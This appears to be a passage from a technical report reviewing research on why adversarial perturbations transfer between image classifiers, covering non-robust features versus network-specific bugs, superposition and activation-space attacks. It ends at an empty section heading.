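The study compares activations rather than preferences. But it shows that VGG-19 and the transformers represent photographs of objects similarly and artificial images quite differently, so agreement between networks on photographs may not predict whether attacks transfer between them.

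## Does an attack built on one network's own features fail elsewhere?

Two networks can differ in the features they have or in the features they prefer, and a small calculation shows how either difference could stop an attack from transferring. Suppose two linear classifiers share a feature $s$. The first also has a private feature $a$, and the second a private feature $b$. For one image, all three features have the value 0.4, and the attacker can move each of them separately at the same cost. Both classifiers give weight 1 to the shared feature and weight 2 to their private one:

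$$C_1 = s + 2a, \qquad C_2 = s + 2b .$$

Both scores are 1.2, and a classifier changes its answer when its score reaches zero. The smallest attack that changes the first classifier's answer lowers each feature in proportion to its weight, $s$ by 0.24 and $a$ by 0.48. This change has an L2 norm (straight-line distance) of 0.54. The same change lowers the second classifier's score only to 0.96. To change that classifier's answer too, an attack in the same direction would have to be five times as large, with a norm of 2.68.

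If we swap the weights, so that both classifiers give weight 2 to $s$ and weight 1 to their private feature, both scores are still 1.2, and the smallest attack that works on the first classifier still has a size of 0.54. But this attack lowers $s$ by 0.48, which brings the second classifier's score down to 0.24, and enlarging the attack to 0.67 in the same direction is enough to flip the second classifier's answer. The classifiers have the same features as before, and only their preference among those features has changed.

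Transfer also depends on which attack is used. With the original weights, an attacker who lowers all three features to zero changes both classifiers' answers with a total change of only 0.69. The smallest attack on the first classifier leaves $b$ alone because $b$ has no effect on that classifier. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) similarly argues that closely aligned decision boundaries make transfer more likely but do not determine whether a particular attack transfers.

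In a real network, features can also overlap, for example through superposition, so an attack on one may change another. Researchers usually don't know which features correspond to $s$, $a$ and $b$.

### Attacks on features that researchers know in advance

The MNIST variant on which attacks failed to transfer comes closest to the calculation, because its designers added a feature that only one of the two models can use. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic one to tell threes from sevens. The quadratic model can also use products of pairs of pixels. On ordinary digits, attacks transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of each image so that they had opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens. Neither pixel predicts the class by itself, so the linear model can't use the feature, but the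 quadratic model can use the product of the two, which predicts the class perfectly.

After training on these images, both models were still easy to attack. Changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled the quadratic model, and a standard gradient attack on the digit fooled the linear one, but neither attack worked on the other model. Fooling both required combining the two perturbations, just as the attacker in the calculation has to lower both $a$ and $b$. This is direct evidence that an attack on a model-specific feature can fail elsewhere. The evidence isn't circular, because the researchers knew which feature was specific before they ran any attack. However, natural photographs may contain no feature that is as predictive as this one and also completely undetectable to one kind of model.

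Tramèr and colleagues also tested a perturbation that they computed from the data rather than from a network. They took the difference between the average three and the average seven and moved every digit along it towards the other class, by an L2 distance of 4. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a deep network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. All four therefore use this difference between the classes to some extent, and the convolutional network uses it least.

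Attacks can also transfer in one direction only. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved that attacks on a large class of two-layer networks transfer to linear classifiers, but that attacks on linear classifiers need not transfer to those networks. They suggest that attacks on more complex models are generally more likely to transfer.

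### Can a new network learn from an attack?

Researchers can't control which features photographs contain, so Ilyas and colleagues used a training experiment to find out what a perturbation contains. For every training image in CIFAR-10, they computed a small targeted attack that made a standard network predict another class, then relabelled the perturbed image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. For example, a picture of a cat has the label "deer", and only the perturbation connects the image to its label.

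They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when the new labels were random and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. Guessing would score 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the new network scored 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with consistent wrong labels. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing that helps it recognise real deer.

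The version with random labels has a flaw. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate it in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels have no correlation with this feature, but an attack that can shift it by 0.1 towards the assigned label creates a correlation of 0.1. A new network could learn from that correlation, and some of its accuracy would then come from a robust feature. With fixed labels this cannot happen. If every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the robust feature starts with a correlation of −1, and the attack only weakens it to −0.9. A network that relied on the feature would misclassify the test images. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed labels is therefore the stronger evidence that the perturbations contain predictive non-robust features.

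Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the relabelled images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50, and measured how well each learned to classify ordinary images. Attacks built on the ResNet-50 transferred most often to normally trained versions of the architectures that had learned most from the perturbations.

This partly avoids the circular definition, because the first measurement is accuracy on clean images, which does not depend on whether any attack succeeds. But the experiment covers only five architectures and uses the same perturbations in both measurements. An architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 might do well on both for reasons unrelated to particular features. The experiment also does not identify the features the networks share.

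### Features or bugs?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other perturbations contain nothing a new network can use. The method changes the direction of each step in projected gradient descent. For a network $f$ under attack, a true class $y$ and a target class $t$, the search minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[\,L(f_i, x, y)\,],$$

where the $f_i$ are ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten at the right one. Nakkiran then tried the attacks on a newly trained network that had played no part in the search. The table gives the results for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

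| | Ordinary attack | Attack built not to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the target class in the source | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Produces the target class in a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the relabelled attacks | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows repeat the training experiment with fixed labels. After training on the non-transferring attacks, the new network scored far below chance on the correct labels because it had learned from the visible content instead. It had seen cats labelled "deer", so it called ordinary cats "deer". Its answers matched such shifted labels 75.9% of the time.

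Nakkiran explains the difference by splitting the gradient into two parts. One part moves the image towards features of the target class. For example, it might add blue to make a dog look like an aeroplane, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. The other part is more or less random and exploits the individual network. An ordinary attack follows both parts, but Nakkiran's construction is meant to follow only the second.

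*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of both model-specific and model-agnostic parts in attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Untargeted perturbations from a single ResNet-50 looked like noise, and VGG-16 could identify the original object from the perturbation alone only about 5% of the time, which is chance for 20 classes. When perturbations for the same image were averaged over 270 networks, they showed the object's outline, and people named it correctly 80.7% of the time. The averaged perturbations also lowered the mean accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbations of the same size from the single network lowered it only to 63.3%. People's ability to name the object is a measure of the feature that does not depend on transfer. However, Menn and colleagues suggest that single perturbations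 look noisy both because the gradient is noisy and because each network has learned only some of the object's features. The part that averaging removes may therefore include some of these features as well as bugs.

A bug can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern to exploit. Nakkiran made images that were all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, changes of only 0.01 altered its classification of almost every test image. To fit the mislabelled images, the network had to bend its decision boundary around them. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

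Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a second function that matches it on all the data but changes sharply between data points. This function meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, so every dataset contains such features and we learn little about the data from their existence. Ilyas and colleagues can answer, as they do to a similar objection, that their training experiment is stricter than the definition.

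Engstrom and colleagues reply that their claim allows for some attacks being bugs. They argue that fixing those bugs would not remove the vulnerability, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also see Nakkiran's result as support, because a new network learns nothing from training on the attacks that don't transfer. When they add these attacks to their plot of learning against transfer, the new point falls close to the existing trend.

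The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that both kinds of attack exist and that standard attacks on CIFAR-10 contain at least some predictive features.

### How common are bugs in ordinary attacks?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, proposed a score that separates the two kinds of attack. They train four more copies of the attacked network, identical except for the seed, and average their outputs. This average, $\tilde f$, is a list of class probabilities. The score compares the list for the original image $x$ with the list for the attacked image $x'$:

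$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho} .$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are, and $\rho$ is its average over pairs of ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the target class. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8 for cats and deer, and an attack that turns "cat" into "deer" for the source moves the ensemble's output by 0.04. The score is then 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the ensemble's output about as much as replacing the cat with a deer would, and a score near 0 means that it hardly changes it.

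Crawford and colleagues applied the score to successful targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated the test on a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which is meant to find weights where small changes barely raise the loss.

| Budget | Standard training: accuracy under attack | Standard training: successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | Sharpness-aware: accuracy under attack | Sharpness-aware: successful attacks scoring below 0.05 |
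|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

With standard training, the share of successful attacks that hardly affected the ensemble fell from about half at the smallest budget to almost none at 8/255. On photographs of house numbers, it fell from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.7% at 16/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that attacks can exploit bugs with smaller perturbations than features require, and that gradient attacks switch to features once the budget is large enough.

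Comparing the two training methods suggests that bugs and fragile features are different weaknesses. Sharpness-aware training removed most of the low-scoring attacks, so bugs became rarer, but it did not make the features more robust. Crawford and colleagues used the ensemble's gradients to measure how large a perturbation must be to fool the network through features the copies share. The average was 0.013, or about 3/255, with either training method, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

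The score measures transfer, so a low score alone is not enough to conclude that an attack contains no features. Crawford and colleagues therefore ran two other checks, using Nakkiran's method to build attacks that do not transfer.

The first check applied the mild alterations that the network had seen in training (mirror images, crops, small rotations and changes of colour). Ordinary attacks with a budget of 16/255 kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Non-transferring attacks kept it 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network returned to the correct label. The second check repeated the training experiment. With random target labels, test accuracy was 62.0% after training on ordinary attacks and 11.3%, close to chance, after training on non-transferring attacks. With fixed labels, the figures were 33.4% and 7.8%.

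Both checks support the view that attacks built not to transfer are mostly bugs. They provide less evidence about the low-scoring attacks in the table, which are ordinary attacks that happened not to affect the ensemble. A weak attack may score low because it moves a shared feature too little to affect the other networks, as in the first version of the two-classifier example. At 1/255, an attack mostly succeeds on images that already lie near the source's decision boundary, and these images may lie further from the other networks' boundaries. Some of the 51.4% could therefore be attacks on features. One could test this by training a new network on those images alone.

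### Differences that the ensemble cannot detect

The five networks in this test differ only in their seed, which limits how well the score can identify model-specific features. Suppose that every ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 learns a feature that no vision transformer learns. An attack on that feature would change the outputs of the other four networks and score close to 1, but it would fail on a transformer. A high score therefore shows only that an attack works on a feature common to networks of one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset.

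The score can also be wrong in the opposite direction. In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, a network learns to recognise cars by their wheels or headlights depending on chance. If the attacked network uses wheels and all four copies use headlights, an attack on the wheels will score close to 0 and count as a bug, even though wheels are a predictive feature. With only four copies, this could happen often. If each copy had an even chance of learning either feature, all four would learn headlights one time in sixteen.

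The training experiment could distinguish this case from a true bug. A new network trained on perturbations that change wheels would learn something about wheels that helps it recognize ordinary cars. The 11.3% shows that the deliberately non-transferring attacks contain little such useful information. Crawford and colleagues note that bugs and features probably form a continuum, and that their assumption may fail for architectures whose results vary a lot between training runs.

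### Same mistakes and different mistakes

An untargeted attack counts as a success if the target network outputs any wrong class, so a high success rate doesn't show that the source and target networks responded to the same feature. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguished between same and different mistakes. When an attack makes the source network classify a cat as a dog, the target makes the same mistake if it also outputs "dog" and a different mistake if it outputs "frog". They counted only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack.

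Researchers ran attacks between networks trained on three ten-class datasets: pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and STL-10, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has larger images. When an attack fooled the target network, the target usually made the same mistake as the source. Random errors among the nine wrong classes would match only one time in nine. Pairs of networks with more transfer also made more of the same mistakes, with a correlation above 0.99. So the perturbations usually push different networks towards the same class, as expected if the perturbations contain features of that class.

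Different mistakes were less common, but they still made up about 20% of the outcomes with a one-step targeted attack on STL-10, even when the two networks had the same architecture and starting weights and differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the images. With larger perturbations, the networks made the same mistake more often, but the share of different mistakes did not fall.

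Waseda and colleagues propose that the two networks use the same features differently. Suppose that a perturbation adds a dog feature with strength 0.6 and a frog feature with strength 0.5. A network that gives the dog feature weight 2 and the frog feature weight 1 computes 1.2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "frog". A network with the opposite weights computes 0.6 for "dog" and 1.0 for "frog". Both networks have both features, but they make different mistakes because their preferences differ.

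One experiment tested whether a single perturbation can hold features of two classes, using an attack that pushes one network towards one randomly chosen class and a second network towards another. The attack succeeded on both networks at once for more than 90% of the images in CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The same attacked images were then used to make two training sets, one labelled with the first network's target classes and the other with the second network's. The table shows how well new networks trained on these sets classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

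| Networks attacked | Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | target class for ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | target class for VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights | target class for the first | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights | target class for the second | 59.2% | 58.9% |

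In the last two rows, the new networks learned from both sets of labels, so the same perturbations contained predictive features of both classes. The second row is more surprising, because a new VGG-16 learned a great deal from the features that had fooled the attacked VGG-16, while a new ResNet-18 learned nothing. The ResNet-18's 10.2% may come from a failed training run, since a new ResNet-18 reached 53.7% in the same test on STL-10. If the run did not fail, the result would fit a feature that VGG networks can pick up and ResNets cannot.

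The experiment shows that different mistakes can result from different uses of the same features. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed the attack to make the two networks err differently. The target classes were also random, so robust features may have leaked into the perturbations and contributed to the accuracy. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether other mechanisms cause some of the mistakes.

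### Networks trained without labels

All the networks so far learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that non-robust features are not generally useful, because networks trained in other ways make little use of them. They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to make two versions of each dataset, one with only the robust features of a classifier trained on labelled images and one with only its non-robust features. They trained networks on each version in four ways and fitted a linear classifier to the representation each network had learned. The table gives the accuracy as a fraction of what the same training method reached with natural images. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

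| Training method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicting labels | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| contrastive learning | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| filling in hidden patches | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| removing noise (a diffusion model) | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

With labels, the non-robust features of CIFAR-10 were as useful as the robust ones, but without labels they lost at least half of their usefulness, and almost all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts tied to one type of training.

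They also found that attacks transferred easily between three architectures trained with labels (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3), but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. In this comparison, the training method mattered more than the architecture. This fits Doshi and colleagues' finding that training objectives can matter more than architecture for recognizing shapes, though both studies compare only a few networks.

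The non-robust features of CIFAR-10 are still somewhat useful. The lowest figure in that column is 0.307, whereas guessing among ten classes would score about 0.11 on this scale for a method that reaches 90% on natural images. In the non-robust dataset, only a faint pattern matches the label, and the visible content is unrelated to it. Training without labels does little to make a network represent the faint pattern rather than the visible object, so the pattern may be much less available to such networks even though it predicts the label.

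The dispute is partly about the word "useful". Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness by the data alone, whereas Li and colleagues require a feature to help under every kind of training. In this report's terms, Li and colleagues found features that are model-agnostic among classifiers trained with labels but largely specific to that group. Engstrom and colleagues raised a similar possibility in 2019, writing that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features that cause adversarial examples.

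Li and colleagues' second argument concerns robust features. If attacks work only through non-robust features, a network trained normally on the robust dataset should be robust, but strong attacks still defeated it. Crawford and colleagues replied with a replication in which an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy at 8/255, while a network trained on the robust dataset kept 2.0%. Only 6.4% of the successful attacks on the latter scored below 0.05, so most of them worked through features rather than bugs. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robust dataset still contains non-robust features, which the network learns again. Their reply does not address the tests across training methods, and their ensemble could not have detected the difference because all its members learned from labels.

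### Attacks that spare chosen networks

Nakkiran's attacks are meant to fail on every network but one. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a search that lets the attacker choose which networks to fool and which to spare. It raises the loss of the networks to be fooled and lowers the loss of those to be spared. In one test, ordinary attacks on a ResNet-50 also fooled a VGG-16 74.8% of the time and a DenseNet-121 79.8% of the time. When the search was set to spare both, those rates fell to 1.1% and 1.6%, while the attack still fooled the ResNet-50 98.4% of the time.

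The attacker had full access to the protected networks, so these low rates could come from steering around their exact decision boundaries rather than from differences in features. In a harder test, the attacker has only the training procedure, trains substitute copies of the networks, computes the attack on the copies and tries it on the originals. The success rate on protected networks still fell to as little as 5.3%. Since the attack had to carry over from each copy to its original, the search must have found some differences between architectures that persist from one training run to the next. Wang and colleagues note that the method works less well when the attacked and protected networks are similar.

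They also trained a ResNet-18 to predict, from a perturbation alone, which of two networks it would fool. The four possible answers (both, only the first, only the second, or neither) were equally common. One classifier for all image classes was right 75% to 79% of the time. That isn't strong evidence of network-specific patterns, because a classifier that perfectly recognised "both" and "neither", perhaps from the strength of the perturbation, and guessed between the other two would also score 75%. Separate classifiers for each image class reached 91% to 92%, which is possible only if they can distinguish at least some perturbations that fool only the first network from those that fool only the second. The perturbations therefore contain learnable signs of which network they will fool, though Wang and colleagues did not establish what those signs are.

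Attacks that fool only one network could in principle serve as its fingerprint. An owner who suspects that someone has copied a network could submit a set of these attack images to the suspected copy and check whether it makes the same mistakes. The attacks would have to fool copies but not independently trained networks. Nakkiran's attacks meet the second condition, since they fail on new networks of the same design, but they may not fool a modified copy, because a small crop or rotation of the image usually undoes them.

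### Does preference predict transfer?

In the two-classifier example, preference alone determines whether a slightly enlarged attack transfers. The evidence from real networks instead mostly concerns whether perturbations contain predictive features and whether other networks can learn them. To test the role of preference, researchers would have to measure which features each network prefers, use those preferences to predict which pairs of networks the same attacks will fool, and then run the attacks. None of the studies described so far does all three for photographs, though two come close.

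*Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) tests attacks built on an edge-detection network against two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet. The second relies less on texture and more on shape. It was 6 points less accurate than the first under one attack and 6 points more accurate under another. The study takes the lower accuracy as a sign that the attack behind it targets shape. Because this infers the attacked feature from which network the attack fooled more, the result can't also be evidence that attacks on shape transfer best to networks that prefer shape.

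Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured how strongly versions of CLIP respond to coarse patterns compared with fine detail, a property related to feature preference. They split images into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies), gradually replaced one of these components with the same component of another image, and recorded how much the network's scores changed. They then took the ratio of the network's sensitivity to coarse patterns to its sensitivity to fine detail. They raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 in a ResNet-50, measured after further training on labelled images, by making its activation functions smoother.

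Networks with a higher ratio resisted transferred attacks better but direct attacks worse. If transferred attacks consist largely of fine detail, a network that responds less to fine detail would be harder to fool with them, as one would expect if preference matters. However, smoother activation functions also change a network in other ways. The ratio measures sensitivity, not which feature determines the classification when two conflict. It also describes one network at a time, whereas the two-classifier example concerns what a source and a target have in common.

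A cleaner test could build on the linear classifiers of Park and colleagues, which used the same fixed features but differed sharply in their preference for texture. Attacks between such classifiers would show how much transfer changes when only that preference changes.

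## What inside two networks makes the same perturbation work on both?

In the two-classifier example, the attacker could change each feature without disturbing the others. Real networks often store features in overlapping ways, so changing one also affects how the network detects another. Two networks can therefore have the same features but respond differently to the same perturbation because they store those features differently.

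### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two activations can hold two features without overlap, in the directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. A third has to lie at an angle to at least one of them, for instance at $v_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$. If an image contains the features with strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the activations are $h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$. The next layer reads a feature by projecting $h$ onto its direction, so its readout of the first feature is

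$$v_1 \cdot h = a_1 + 0.71\,a_3 .$$

An image that contains only the third feature, with strength 1, therefore also gives readouts of 0.71 for the first and second. Superposition always causes some of this spillover, which is called interference. Interference does little harm on ordinary images if most features are absent from most of them. But an attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

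Suppose a second network stores the third feature at $(0.71, -0.71)$ instead. Both networks use the three readouts as class scores, and in both the first class leads the second by 1 point. An attacker lowers the third feature by 1. In the first network, both scores fall by 0.71, so the lead stays the same. In the second, the first class loses 0.71 and the second class gains 0.71, which puts the second class ahead by 0.41. Both networks have all three features, but the perturbation reverses the order of the two classes in only one of them.

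### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

This pair of arrangements comes from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), which tested the idea on artificial data. Each input lists evidence for several classes as numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the input $x$ into fewer activations than there are classes, $h = W_e x$, and computes the class scores from them, $z = W_d h$. The correct class of a perturbed input can be computed from its totals, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's predicted class but not the correct class.

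Suppose the attacker wants class $t$ to overtake class $s$. Let $w_t$ and $w_s$ be the rows of $W_d$ that compute their scores. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the difference between the scores by $(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\delta$. Among perturbations of a given length, this change is largest when $\delta$ points in the direction

$$W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

The perturbation changes each input number according to how far that number's direction inside the network points towards $t$ and away from $s$. Evidence for an unrelated third class also changes if its direction overlaps with those of $t$ and $s$.

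Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched the direction predicted by the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The controls are more informative. When the network had as many activations as classes, it stored the classes without overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two activations, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

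To study transfer, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different seeds on three kinds of data. In the first, evidence for each class appeared independently. In the second, evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together. In the third, the classes formed a circle, and evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere little. Stronger correlations therefore leave fewer possible arrangements. The researchers measured the angles between class directions within each network and correlated them across networks.

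| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangement (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.18 | 5% |
| between pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| around a circle | 0.92 | 98% |

Every network had to use the evidence for every class, so attacks can fail to transfer even between networks that share all their features. The researchers also knew the features before they ran any attack, which avoids the circular definition. But the three conditions differ in their data as well as in the networks' geometry, so the data might account for part of the rise.

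Stevinson and colleagues also prove that rotating the whole arrangement does not matter. Suppose a second network multiplies every input direction and every readout direction by the same rotation $Q$, for which $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity. Its best attack is then

$$(QW_e)^{\top}(Qw_t - Qw_s) = W_e^{\top}Q^{\top}Q(w_t - w_s) = W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s),$$

the same as before. In the small example, turning all three directions by 30 degrees would preserve the angles between them and hence the attack. Moving only the third direction changes the angles, and no rotation can undo that.

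### Does this happen in image classifiers?

The transfer rates and the proofs concern artificial networks. To study real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how far an attack that turns "truck" into "car" would push the image towards each of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two activations and 0.16 when it had ten.

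Overlap in the last layer therefore predicts an attack's side effects well in a tightly compressed network and poorly in one with as many activations as classes. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can also produce this compression. In transformers without an unusually narrow layer, it reduced the activations to about eight effective dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

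However, the narrow layer had little effect on how vulnerable the networks were. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, accuracy under attack was 11.5% when the layer had two activations and 13.8% when it had ten. Overlap between class directions is therefore unlikely to be the main weakness of these networks, although earlier layers may contain other overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

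Networks trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes in similar ways, which should help transfer. But when the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on 14 million images, the arrangement varied at random from one run to the next. If geometry drives transfer, attacks that exploit these overlaps should transfer worse between the pretrained networks, even though those networks are more accurate. The researchers do not report whether attacks transferred between the image classifiers.

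In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 activations and reconstruct them. When features occurred more rarely, the networks stored more of them in superposition and were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so superposition and robustness each affected the other.

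Their evidence from real classifiers is less direct, because they had no way to measure or change superposition in a ResNet. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s that had been adversarially trained at different strengths, reasoning that a layer with more overlapping features is harder to reconstruct. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks. Projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active dictionary entries in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by disturbing many features at once.

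Both results have other possible explanations. Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so a robust network may have fewer features to store. A dictionary trained on ordinary images may need more entries to describe the unusual activations that an attack produces. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measures are proxies and that other causes may contribute. These experiments also concern vulnerability rather than transfer.

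Superposition suggests another explanation for the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis propose that a new network can learn real classes from perturbations because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. The new network would then have to pick up some of those features even though it stores them differently.

### The same function in different coordinates

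The rotated network computes exactly the same scores as the original, so any change to the pixels must affect both equally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that changes to the activations can affect two such networks differently. The first network computes a score $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its activations. The second has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and readout weights $Q^{\top}w$, for any invertible matrix $Q$. The two changes cancel, so the second network gives each image the same score as the first. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the activations, the first score changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$.

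In the earlier example of furriness and roundness, network A has one neuron for each feature, and network B's neurons $g_1$ and $g_2$ mix the two. Suppose both networks score "dog" by furriness alone, which B computes as $0.71g_1 + 0.71g_2$. If an attacker lowers the first neuron by 1 and raises the second by 1 in each network, A's score falls by 1, but B's doesn't change because the two effects cancel. Any perturbation of the pixels that reduces furriness by 1, however, would lower both scores by 1.

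An activation attack on a large layer is very unlikely to keep its effect in the second network by chance. If $Q$ is a random rotation of 512 activations, the attack has on average about 3.5% of its original strength there, and half the time it pushes the score in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. Perturbations of the images worked about as well on new networks as on those used to compute them, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the activations rarely transferred, even when the researchers computed them on several networks at once. Perturbations of first-layer activations transferred most, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there. The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, far above 8/255, which is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The image attacks may therefore have relied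 partly on clearly visible patterns.

A direction found in only one network may therefore still represent a feature that both networks have. If researchers find the direction for furriness in network A, add the same vector to network B's activations and see no effect, B may still use furriness but represent it along a different direction. To test this, they first have to translate the direction into B's activation space, for example with a linear map like the one Jiralerspong and Bricken trained between language models.

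Attacks on activations can transfer between networks whose activation coordinates already match. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one language model in several ways and found that attacks on one version's internal representations often worked on the others. The versions' activations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Some of the independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on a similarity measure that ignores rotation. A high score on such a measure can indicate shared structure, but it doesn't show whether the same activation attack will work on both models.

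This is compatible with the importance of angles in Stevinson and colleagues' networks. Gupta and colleagues' matrix $Q$ can change the angles between features, but the readout changes to compensate. In Stevinson and colleagues' networks, the readout directions nearly match the feature directions, so changing the angles usually changes the scores. Independently trained classifiers also don't compute exactly the same function.

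### When must a perturbation work on both?

Tramèr and colleagues worked out conditions under which shifting an image along the line between two classes' average images must fool a model. They had tried this perturbation on threes and sevens. They treated each model as activations $\phi(x)$ followed by a linear readout with weights $w$.

The first condition is that the readout weights point to some extent along the line between the two classes' average activations. Let $\Delta$ be the cosine of the angle between them, which has to be large compared with the model's error rate. The second condition is that the model turns the shift in pixels mainly into a shift along that same line. If we measure shifts in units of half the distance between the average activations, the average push towards the wrong class must be at least

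$$1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta} \times \text{the average sideways shift}.$$

For the quadratic model, $\Delta$ was 0.51. If the average sideways shift were 0.5, the push would have to be at least 1.48. The theorem then guarantees that the perturbation fools the model on some inputs, but it doesn't determine how many.

The linear model, the quadratic model and the fully connected network all met the second condition. The convolutional network didn't, but the perturbation still fooled it on some digits. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. They also link transfer to whether a difference between the classes in the pixels remains in each model's activations, which researchers can check before attacking.

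Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many separate attacks two networks share by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that each fooled the source network. For two fully connected MNIST networks, they found an average of 44 such directions per image, of which 25 also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, they found 15, of which only about 2 transferred. Two networks can therefore share some weaknesses on an image and differ in others.

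### Rough loss surfaces as a rival explanation

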